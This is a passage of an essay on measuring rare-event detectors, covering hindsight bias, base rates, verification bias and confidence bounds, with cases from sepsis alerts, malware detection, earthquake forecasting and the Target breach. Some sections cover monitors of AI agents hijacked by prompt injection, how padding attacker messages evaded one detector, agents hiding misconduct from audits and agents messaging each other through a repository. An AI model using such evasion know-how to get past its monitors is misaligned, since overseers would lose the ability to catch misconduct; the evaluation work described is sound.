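The effect of moving the threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose the operators set it just below the score of the one known attack. If the next attack is of the same general kind, it is as likely to score lower as higher, so it has a 50% chance of raising an alarm. In the replay, the detection rate was 100%. If the operators have k past attacks and set the threshold just below the lowest score among them, the next attack escapes only if it scores lower than all the others. Each of the k + 1 attacks is equally likely to be the lowest, so:

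chance that the next attack raises an alarm = k / (k + 1)

With nine past attacks this is 90%, and reaching 99% takes 99 past attacks. The formula assumes that attackers do not change their methods, but an attacker who has read a public report on the earlier attacks may do better than the formula predicts.

Trying several versions of a detector has a similar effect. Suppose a team has ten versions, each of which independently catches 30% of attacks. There is a 97% chance that at least one catches the known attack. If the team picks that version and reports the result, it still has a detector that catches 30% of attacks. Versions of the same detector usually miss the same attacks, so the real chance is lower, but a team can easily try more than ten. This is especially easy with an AI monitor that follows written instructions, because every new wording is another version. Someone who has just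 read about agents leaving messages for each other in a software repository can add a sentence about software repositories and replay the incident within minutes.

It is reasonable to improve a detector this way, and the team should include the sentence. But the team has to freeze the new version and test it on other cases before saying how good it is.

### Clear cases and clear non-cases

Testers often choose the examples that are easiest to label. In medicine, they may try a new test on patients with unmistakable disease and healthy volunteers. But doctors use it on people who are harder to classify, such as those with mild or early disease and those who have similar symptoms for another reason.

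*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) estimated how much a study's design can inflate a test's apparent accuracy. It compared 218 evaluations of medical tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. Studies that compared people already known to have the disease with a separate control group had odds ratios three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of the patients doctors would actually test.

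For example, a test with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that ratio to 48 corresponds to a detection rate of about 87% and a false positive rate of about 13%. With a base rate of 1%, precision would appear to be 6.5% when it is really 3.9%.

An attack becomes famous because someone noticed it, traced it and found that it had done serious damage. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing from the records, and are probably the hardest to detect. A detector that catches every attack in an organisation's records may therefore miss many of the attacks that nobody noticed.

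Even careful researchers leave out doubtful cases. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested programs that detect malicious Android apps. The study classed an app as harmless if no antivirus product had flagged it and as malicious if at least four had. About 13% of the apps in the archive it used fell in between. These were excluded because including them would have put detectors designed with a different definition of malware at a disadvantage. That is a fair reason for comparing detectors, but an app store has to decide about the doubtful apps too, so detectors are likely to perform worse there than in the study.

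### Training on the future

Pendlebury and colleagues mainly studied another advantage that testers accidentally give detectors: information from the future. Developers of malware detectors usually collect thousands of apps, train a detector on some of them and test it on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common method, they divide the apps at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Because the division is random, a detector may be trained on apps from 2016 and then tested on apps from 2015.

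Splitting malware samples randomly into training and test data makes the test too easy because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A detector trained on one member of a family can usually recognise the others. In a random split, nearly every family has a member in the training data, but in real use new families appear that no detector has been trained on. Testing a detector on a random split is therefore like testing a signature that was written after the attack.

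Pendlebury and colleagues repeated the tests with the training data strictly earlier than the test data. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) later extended the work to 259,230 apps from five years. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. A perfect detector scores 1. In all these tests, about 10% of the apps were malicious, which is close to estimates of the real share.

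| Detector and apps | Random split | Training data earlier than test data |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, apps from 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, apps from 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, apps from 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, apps from 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The ranking of detectors can also change. MaMaDroid's developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, the highest published score among the three detectors in the 2018 study, but 86% of the apps in their test were malicious. When the test had a realistic share of malware and the training apps were older than the test apps, MaMaDroid performed worst of the three and a detector based on deep learning performed best.

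Hindsight explains only part of the fall in these scores, because the scores in the right-hand column also reflect the age of the detector. The researchers trained each detector on apps from 2014 and did not update it during the two or four years of the test, whereas a security company would retrain it regularly. A regularly updated detector will usually score between the two columns.

Another, subtler error arises when the malicious and harmless apps come from different periods. The detector may then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by checking for functions that Android did not yet have when the malware was written. This error raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the 2024 study, so its effect is hard to predict.

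Errors of this kind are more common in security research than the base-rate fallacy. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers for the fallacy and found that 73% of them had data snooping, which means training a detector on data that would not be available in practice, including data from the future. They found sampling bias, where the data do not represent the cases that the detector will meet, at least partly present in 90%. These percentages do not measure how much the errors changed the results. Pendlebury and colleagues note that a flawed test gives misleading results whichever measure researchers choose, so reporting the right one, such as precision, does not remove these errors.

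### Sepsis alerts that came after the doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, developed a model that reads a patient's record every 20 minutes and scores the patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where a score of six or more raises an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of the stays.

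Doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria for it. They then order blood cultures, measure blood lactate, or give antibiotics and fluids. These actions go into the patient's record, so a model that uses the record can detect the doctors' suspicion. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time. The area under the curve in the table is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

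| Scores included | Area under the curve | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, precision is about the same as the base rate. Bayes' rule gives a false positive rate of roughly 20% in all three rows. So before the doctors had acted, the model flagged about one in five patients who would develop sepsis and about one in five who would not, which is no better than choosing patients at random.

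The bottom row is a severe test, because clinicians may order a blood culture as a routine precaution, and the record contains less for the model to use early in a stay. If only antibiotics and fluids count as signs of suspicion, the area under the curve is 0.55, which is slightly better than guessing but far below 0.87.

Other work at the same hospital had already cast doubt on the model. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 stays. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays, a load that can overwhelm the staff who have to respond. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two emergency departments, cites matching earlier hospital results, with a detection rate of 33% and a precision of 12%.

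Epic disputes this. A spokesperson told Becker's, a hospital trade publication, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients. Both accounts could be right, because an alert may help even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by getting a nurse to give the antibiotics sooner. That benefit would come from a faster response, so it would not be evidence that the model recognises sepsis before doctors do.

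Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays and reports areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, though with low precision and many alerts. Those values are high, but the first version also reached 0.87 when the researchers included scores from the whole stay. Testing whether the new version warns doctors of anything they don't already suspect would again require leaving out the later scores.

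Records of a security breach can mislead in the same way. Once an analyst becomes suspicious, she may open a ticket, increase logging or disconnect a machine, and these actions add entries to the records. If the tester replays the whole file, the detector may raise its alarm on the analyst's response. The tester should therefore cut the records off at the moment someone first became suspicious and check whether the detector had raised an alarm by then.

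### Why a failed replay is more informative

Searching for signs afterwards, choosing a threshold to fit the event, testing on an unusually clear case and using data from the future all tend to make a detector look better in a replay test. If it still raises no alarm, that is strong evidence against it. Epic's first model missed 21% of sepsis cases even when every score up to discharge was counted, so timing can't explain those misses.

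One miss does not refute a supplier's claim of a 90% detection rate, though, because a detector with that rate still misses one attack in ten. If the claim were true, the chance of three misses in three unrelated attacks would be only 1 in 1,000. The tester also has to check that the replay matches the original situation, since a detector may fail because the organisation has deleted logs that were available on the day.

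If the logs never existed, the replay has revealed a gap in coverage. The detector had no data on the attack, so it could not have caught it at any threshold. This is perhaps the most useful thing a replay can find. The finding does not depend on the base rate, and hindsight hardly affects it, since the organisation either recorded the activity or did not. The remedy is clearly to collect the missing records, although this will also give the detector more harmless activity to raise alarms on.

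A successful replay can also be informative if nobody has adjusted the detector to the event. Suppose an organisation does not know whether its detector catches 90% of attacks or only 10%. If it replays an attack that played no part in the detector's design, an alarm multiplies the odds that the detector is the 90% one by nine, because that detector is nine times as likely to raise an alarm. If the team has tuned the detector until it raises an alarm on that attack, the alarm is certain in either case and the odds do not change.

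## How to measure a detector when real events are few

An alarm on an attack that nobody used in designing the detector is evidence that the detector works, but most organisations have only a few such attacks to test on. Harmless activity is plentiful, but testers need a great deal of it because the false positive rates that matter for rare events are so low. In both cases, testers can use statistics to calculate exactly how much a small count can support.

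### One catch out of one

Suppose a detector catches the only attack in its test. Its detection rate in the test is 100%, but a detector that catches just 5% of attacks would have had a 5% chance of the same result. To see what a result supports, statisticians look for the lowest detection rate at which a result at least this good would still have a 5% chance. The test then rules out every lower rate at 95% confidence. If the detection rate is d, the chance of n catches out of n is d^n, so the bound is:

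d = 0.05^(1/n)

When the detector misses some attacks, the bound comes from the binomial distribution in the same way. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces the method to Clopper and Pearson (1934).

| Attacks caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | above 5% |
| 3 of 3 | above 37% |
| 9 of 10 | above 61% |
| 10 of 10 | above 74% |
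| 29 of 29 | above 90% |
| 299 of 299 | above 99% |

One catch is consistent with a detection rate of 6% or 50%, so it does not suggest that the rate is near 5%. Other knowledge can sometimes rule out such rates. A signature that matches a particular malicious file will catch every exact copy of that file, so nobody needs to test it on 29 copies. This reasoning no longer applies once an attacker changes the file.

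The attacks in the table also have to be independent. Ten flagged records from one intrusion count as one detection, and ten intrusions by the same group with the same tools may not add much more evidence than one.

### Three hundred thousand harmless cases

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the false positive rate. If a detector has a false positive rate of f, the chance that it raises no false alarm in n harmless cases is (1 − f)^n. The bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

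(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

f ≈ 3 / n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not occur in any trial. By this rule, if none of 1,500 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

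Axelsson's small installation needed a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. To show that a detector achieves this, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms, which is three days of the installation's traffic. A detector with exactly the required rate would raise three false alarms on average in that time and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. A detector ten times better would have a 74% chance. A tester who allows ten false alarms needs about 1.7 million harmless events to support the same bound. Three ordinary days are also a poor sample of a year, since they probably leave out the accountant's filing deadline.

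Measuring false positives takes less work than it seems, because they can only be among the alarms. The tester has to investigate the alarms but only needs to count everything else.

A reported rate of zero means very little without the number of cases, because none in 20 and none in 20,000 are both 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about percentages without a denominator in its examination of results published by AI developers. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is a good example of how to report a zero. Its test of an AI evaluation procedure produced no false admissions among 20 components, and it reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate, below a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand.

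How much a clean test result shows depends on the rate in question. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, in response to some critics of AI safety testing who have concluded that clean results are close to worthless. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, the result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Similarly, a few hundred cases without an alarm are good evidence against a detector having a false positive rate of 1%, but almost no evidence about a rate of 1 in 100,000.

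### What the area under the curve hides

Research papers often report results at every threshold instead of choosing one. They usually do this with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. The area under this curve, the figure that made Epic's sepsis model look good, is the chance that a real case gets a higher score than a harmless one.

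The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but when events are rare, only rates very close to 0 are usable. A detector that scores every intrusion above 99% of harmless events and below the other 1% has an area of 0.99, which looks almost perfect. In Axelsson's installation, however, about 1,000 harmless events a day would score higher than any intrusion, and the security officer would have to check all of them before reaching an intrusion.

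Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors on an AI agent whose input contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The monitors used the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Each test case consisted of ten attempts. One monitor had an area under the curve of 0.92. Gao set its threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of cases would have a false alarm on any of the ten attempts. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the result insufficiently supported. Even so, zero detections in 38 cases rule out a detection rate above 7.6% with 95% confidence.

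A precision–recall curve makes this kind of failure easier to see. It plots precision against the detection rate, and precision measures false alarms against real alarms rather than against the large number of harmless cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a detector on 1,000 real and 1,000 harmless cases, then on 1,000 real and 10,000 harmless ones. At one threshold, it caught 500 real cases in both tests, with 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve did not change.

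One study tested programs that search a worm's genome for a type of small gene, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the largest area under the ROC curve, 0.886, had an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.054. Another program had a smaller ROC area, 0.772, but nearly twice the precision–recall area, 0.106. A researcher with time to check only the top candidates might have chosen the wrong program by looking at the ROC curve. Of 33 comparable studies with unbalanced data, 22 used ROC curves and four used precision–recall curves.

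Precision–recall curves change with the base rate of the test data, which can even reverse the ranking of two detectors (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020, *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*). A curve without a stated base rate is therefore hard to interpret. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the common belief that the area under the precision–recall curve is generally the better measure for rare events. They show that this measure can favour improvements for groups in which real cases are more common, at the expense of other groups.

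This is a sound objection to ranking detectors by either area. Someone who has to answer alarms needs a more specific figure, the detection rate at the highest false positive rate the alarm budget allows. The tester has to choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the results on another, because a threshold can perform differently on new data. Two of Gao's monitors had thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% in the test.

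Choosing the threshold also requires enough harmless cases. Gao uses at least 59 independent ones to establish with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the false positive rate below 5%. The same formula gives 29 for a 10% limit. One of Gao's data sets had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold for it, although it could have reported a false positive rate of zero by setting one so high that nothing raised an alarm.

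### From the test set to the real base rate

Testers usually include a far larger share of attacks than occurs in practice, because otherwise they would have too few to measure the detection rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

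Precision measured on such data is far too high, but it is easy to convert using odds:

odds in use = odds in test × (prior odds in use / prior odds in test)

Suppose a detector has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half attacks. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1 and the odds that an alarm is real are 19 to 1, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 19. If one case in 1,000 is an attack in practice, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the odds that an alarm is real fall to 19 to 999, which is a precision of 1.9%.

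*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies this conversion to its own results. Its detector looks for AI agents that have failed at their task. In the test, 144 of the 165 runs were failures, and precision was between 97% and 99%. With a detection rate of 63% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did.

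Some testers try to avoid the conversion by discarding cases until the test set has a realistic base rate. Brabec and colleagues recommend keeping all the data and converting the result, because discarding cases throws away information about the error rates. Even then, there may be too few harmless cases to estimate the false positive rate reliably. With 10,000 harmless cases and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a test produces about ten false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the rate then runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand, so for a rare event the estimate of precision is uncertain by a factor of almost four.

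The conversion corrects only the base rate. It assumes that the harmless cases in the test resemble those in practice, and Abbasi and colleagues found that precision depends heavily on the mix of harmless cases. One of their detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With the test set's own mixture, precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. An organisation whose staff do a lot of unusual but legitimate work should expect precision closer to 3.9%.

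### Attacks that nobody looks for

All these calculations assume that the tester knows which cases are real events. In practice, people usually investigate the cases that raised an alarm and not the others. A missed attack then goes into the records as harmless activity, and the detector appears to have missed nothing. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate verification bias with an imaginary cancer screening programme in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the flagged patients and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in five. The scan flagged 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among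 the 100 flagged patients and 50 among the 400 others, so the real detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction works only if enough unflagged cases are checked. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected detection rate would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. A single patient out of 500 can change the estimate by ten percentage points or more. In a larger simulation, Cronin and Vickers created 5,000 patients and a test with a true area under the curve of 0.75. They checked about 10% of the patients, mostly those with high scores, and applied the standard correction. Five runs on the same patients gave estimates from 0.55 to 0.85.

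Verification bias is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. It also occurs in policing. Some American police officers learn to judge from a person's behaviour and appearance whether they have taken drugs. In two of the three studies that established the method, researchers ran laboratory tests only on people the officers had judged to be under the influence, according to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*.

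Security teams are in the same position if they investigate only alarms. Suppose a company has confirmed nine attacks, and its detector flagged all of them. By the binomial formula, nine out of nine would support a detection rate above 72%. But the company found these attacks because the detector flagged them, so the detector would have a perfect record even if it had missed a thousand others.

### Auditing the quiet cases

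Reviewers can estimate how many real events a detector misses by examining a random sample of cases that raised no alarm. Suppose ten million sessions of AI agents raised no alarm, and reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no misconduct. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged sessions, or 30,000, could still contain misconduct. If the detector has caught 50 real cases, its detection rate could be anything from less than 0.2% to 100%.

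To show that the detector catches at least half of the misconduct, the reviewers would have to rule out more than 50 misses in ten million sessions. They would need to read about 600,000 sessions without finding a miss, far more than most organisations could manage. The small audit is still worth doing because it would reveal misconduct if it were common. If 1% of quiet sessions contained misconduct, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be less than 1 in 20,000.

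Reviewers may prefer to read the sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses seem most likely. This helps them find misses but is a poor way to put an upper limit on the total. Suppose they read 900 of the 100,000 sessions closest below the threshold and 100 of the other 9.9 million, and again find nothing. There are then at most about 330 misses in the first group, but there could be nearly 300,000 in the second, which is where an agent that hides its misconduct well would be.

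The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise misconduct when they read it. If they notice only half of it, 1,000 sessions they judge clean provide only as much evidence as 500 would with perfect reviewers, and the 30,000 becomes 60,000.

### Freezing the detector and replaying the whole stream

A claim about a detector needs a test that the detector could fail. Before the test, the team has to freeze the detector's version, its threshold, the unit it counts and the criterion for success, so that they can't tune these to the known event. Before they first ran one of their monitors, Abbasi and colleagues wrote an analysis plan and registered its hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. Any edit to the text would change the hash, so anyone can later confirm that the plan is the original. Freezing a detector does not make the test cases realistic, though, and a frozen detector gradually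 goes out of date.

The easiest way to improve on an ordinary replay is to run the frozen detector over all the records, perhaps six months of activity instead of the day of the attack. This shows how many alarms staff would have faced and where the attack would have ranked among them. If 300 harmless sessions in the same week scored higher than the attack, reviewers who could examine 100 a week would not have reached it by working down the list. A supplier that has replayed an incident has usually done most of the work for this test already, so it is fair to ask for the result.

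Replaying the whole stream still leaves only one attack from which to estimate the detection rate. The old records may also have influenced the detector's design without anyone intending it. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) note in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* that modellers may consciously or unconsciously build features of past data into a model. Holding back part of the data does not fully solve the problem, because the modellers may have seen that part too.

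### Running silently on live traffic

In a silent run, the detector reads live activity and records its alarms, but staff do not act on them. The designers cannot have seen this activity beforehand, so the false positive rate is more trustworthy than one from a replay. A silent run also exposes practical faults, such as logs that arrive six hours late, which a replay of complete records would hide.

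A trial run in which staff don't act on alarms reveals little about the detection rate, because a month may pass without an attack. It also can't test how staff respond, and their response may change after the first hundred false alarms. If the detector flags a real attack, ignoring the alarm would let the attack continue. A sensible team will have someone check the most serious alarms during the run, even though this makes the test less clean.

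### Planting test events

An organisation can measure the detection rate without waiting for real attacks by staging its own. If 29 independent staged attacks all raise alarms, the result supports a detection rate above 90% for attacks of that kind. If the staff on duty do not know about the exercise, it also tests whether they read the alarm, believe it and respond in time, which no replay can do.

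Staged attacks may differ from real ones in ways that a detector can exploit. AgentDrift is a collection of 12,536 agent sessions written by a language model, some of them under attack. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on the words in these sessions, and it achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.999. On sessions from AgentDojo, another set of tests, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The detector had learned how the AgentDrift sessions were written. For instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but in only 5% of those under attack. AgentDojo has a similar flaw, since five fixed phrases appear in almost all its successful attacks and in none of its harmless sessions.

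Small changes by an attacker can matter just as much. Another detector in the study relied partly on the length of the text an agent received from its tools. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each attacker's message, the detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer messages would still have fooled the agents.

Planted events can still be useful despite these results. AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's actions serve the user's request, had an area under the curve of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It was not trained on either collection, so it had probably not learned the quirks of that test, although its developers had also evaluated it there. Even so, at an attack rate of 2%, only about 10% of its alarms would be real attacks. The best safeguard is to have people who have not seen the detector stage the attacks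 and change their methods each time. Even then, the measured rate applies only to the attacks they thought of.

### Registering forecasts in advance

Earthquake scientists also study rare events, and their field has a long history of disputed predictions. Since 2007 an international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), has specialised in testing forecasts against future earthquakes, although it also runs some tests on past ones. According to Schorlemmer and colleagues, researchers first agree on the region, period, data source and statistical tests. Each research group then submits a complete forecast "with zero degrees of freedom", and cannot reinterpret it later. By 2018 the project was testing more than four hundred models and model versions.

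Researchers combined a successful Californian earthquake forecasting model with other models and adjusted the combinations to fit earthquakes from 2006 to 2010. On those earthquakes, five of the combinations were significantly better than the original model. In a CSEP experiment, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022, *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*) then tested 16 combinations on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more that struck the region from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly better than the original, though 40 earthquakes, several of them in clusters, may be too few to reveal a modest improvement.

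Models can also do well in forward tests. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models that CSEP ran automatically between 2007 and 2018. The models made more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, which the researchers compared with 597 earthquakes. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes and about two-thirds with their locations.

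A company could register a similar forecast for a detector, for example that a particular version, at a particular threshold, will flag at least 80% of the attacks the company confirms by other means, with no more than 20 alarms a day. The attacks must be confirmed by other means to avoid verification bias. But with five such attacks a year, the company would need almost three years to collect 14, the smallest number that can support a rate above 80%, and the detector would have to catch them all. The company would probably have replaced the detector by then. Schorlemmer and colleagues face the same difficulty with 50-year forecasts. They point out that a single earthquake to which a model assigns zero probability can refute the model at once, but that, strictly speaking, a long-term forecast can't be confirmed until its period ends.

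Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can react to a published forecast by trying to stay below the registered threshold. The company can limit this risk by publishing only a hash of the forecast and revealing the details when the test is over.

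## What happens between an alarm and a response

Freezing a threshold or registering a forecast helps measure how well a detector raises alarms, but an alarm does not stop an attack. In most large organisations, the alarm goes to a security operations centre, a team that watches computers and networks for intrusions and responds to them. Some organisations run their own centre, and others hire an outside company.

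### The route of an alarm

Detectors, servers and network devices send their records to a central system, which groups related alerts into a single alarm. For example, an unusual login and a large download from the same machine might reach staff as one alarm. An analyst takes a first look, known as triage, and either closes the alarm or investigates it, for instance by checking whether the activity is continuing and which programs were running. If the alarm still looks serious, staff escalate it, usually under a written procedure, to someone who can block an address, disconnect a machine or suspend an account.

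The person who judges an alarm often cannot act on it. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst at an outside company said the team could notify customers of an attack but had no authority to shut down anything on the customers' networks.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a nine-person centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. Between April 2018 and July 2022, its network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts, or about 75,000 a day. If all nine people worked eight hours a day and examined 12 alerts an hour, the pace Erbacher assumed, they would get through 864 alerts a day, or about 1%. Software therefore has to group or dismiss nearly all the alerts before a person looks at them. Since 2020, the centre has also had a router that handles some alerts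 automatically, for example by blocking the source address.

Over twenty years the centre recorded 227 successful attacks, and it still detected 66% of them on the day they happened. But four of the 11 attacks in the period with alert data raised no network alert, so reading every alert would not have revealed them.

### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security centres and then interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. One interviewee said that 99% of alarms are false positives and that the team still has to look at them all.

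Yet the people surveyed were divided on whether detectors are inadequate. In an earlier study, Kokulu and colleagues even found that the 18 staff they interviewed did not consider false positives a significant problem. The interviews suggest this is because analysts distinguish a false alarm, where the event never happened, from a benign trigger, where the detector correctly matched the condition it was set to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a detector may accurately report every computer with an outdated and vulnerable version of Java, but many companies keep the old version because other software depends on it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers.

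It is not always clear whether an alarm is a false positive. One centre had a customer that apparently sold folding tables, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack on its database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The words matched the detector's rule, but there was no attack. Slowik (2022), in *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"*, argues that an alarm is a false positive only if the behaviour described by the rule did not occur. If it occurred but was harmless, the mistake is in assuming that such behaviour indicates an attack. He warns against simply deleting the rule, since the organisation would then miss the same behaviour by an attacker.

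Benign triggers can take longer to dismiss than false alarms because the technical evidence supports the alarm, and only knowledge of the organisation shows that the activity is harmless. One team investigated a flood of unfamiliar network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Assuming such an explanation can also lead staff to dismiss something serious, as with the port sweep at OpenAI.

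Alahmadi and colleagues recruited their interviewees through managers, mostly at security companies in Britain, so their study is better evidence that analysts make this distinction than of how common benign triggers are. Yang and colleagues report that 49% of the network alerts at one centre were benign triggers.

### Why false positive percentages disagree

Yang and colleagues also found that 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks and at least 27% to failed attacks. The centre could therefore describe the same alerts in three ways.

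| What counts as a real alarm | Share real | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Successful and failed attacks | 27% | 73% |
| Anything the detector correctly matched | 76% | 24% |

A centre that reports 24% false positives may have the same detector and the same attackers as one that reports 99.99%. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, one respondent said that one investigated alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. These answers don't show which respondent had the better detector.

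The share of alerts connected with real attacks also depends on what counts as one alert. In November 2021 an attacker took over a database server at the Illinois facility and used it to attack other computers. A scan of 250 machines produced one alert, while 1,069 login attempts produced 1,069 alerts. If the tool had merged the login attempts into one alert, that share would have fallen, although the centre would have known just as much.

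A few rules can also determine the false positive percentage of a whole centre. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a working centre with about 290,000 detection rules. The centre classes about 9,000 of them as informational, a category that includes rules with so many false positives that analysts use them only as supporting evidence or when they go looking for attacks themselves. Of the other rules, only 791 raised any alerts during the study, and a minority of those caused much of the unnecessary work. If the centre reclassified the noisiest of these as informational, its false positive percentage could fall immediately, even though the rules would still detect the same things.

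A hindsight claim may rest on a replay in which a rule matched the attack, even if the rule was informational and nobody would have received an alarm. Staff also write exceptions into rules to suppress alarms about activity known to be harmless, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. A tester who replays an attack against a fresh copy of the rule, without its exceptions, may therefore be testing a different detector from the one that was running.

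### The alarms at Target

In late 2013, thieves stole data on about 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detector made by the security company FireEye. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, describes what happened, based on press coverage and expert analyses.

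By 30 November the attackers had put malware on most of Target's tills to copy card data. That day they also installed a program on one of its servers to send the data out, and they updated it around midnight on 2 December. The FireEye detector raised urgent alerts each time. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious activity on the same server around 28 November. The stolen data left the network for two weeks, starting on 2 December. Target's executives said they learned of the breach on 12 December, from the Department of Justice.

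The first three links held: the detector covered the right server, it raised an alarm, and someone looked. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, staff in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Target's centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. The detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. That is a common choice, because centres that see many false positives fear that an automatic response will disrupt the business.

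A Businessweek article that Schneier quotes in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* called the alarms impossible to miss and argued that a proper response would have prevented the theft. The claim about prevention is plausible, because the first alerts came two days before any data left. Calling the alarms impossible to miss is a hindsight claim. If Target's staff received ten urgent alerts a month, ignoring the ones about the breach was negligent, but if they received thousands, someone was bound to ignore a real one eventually. The Senate report does not give the number.

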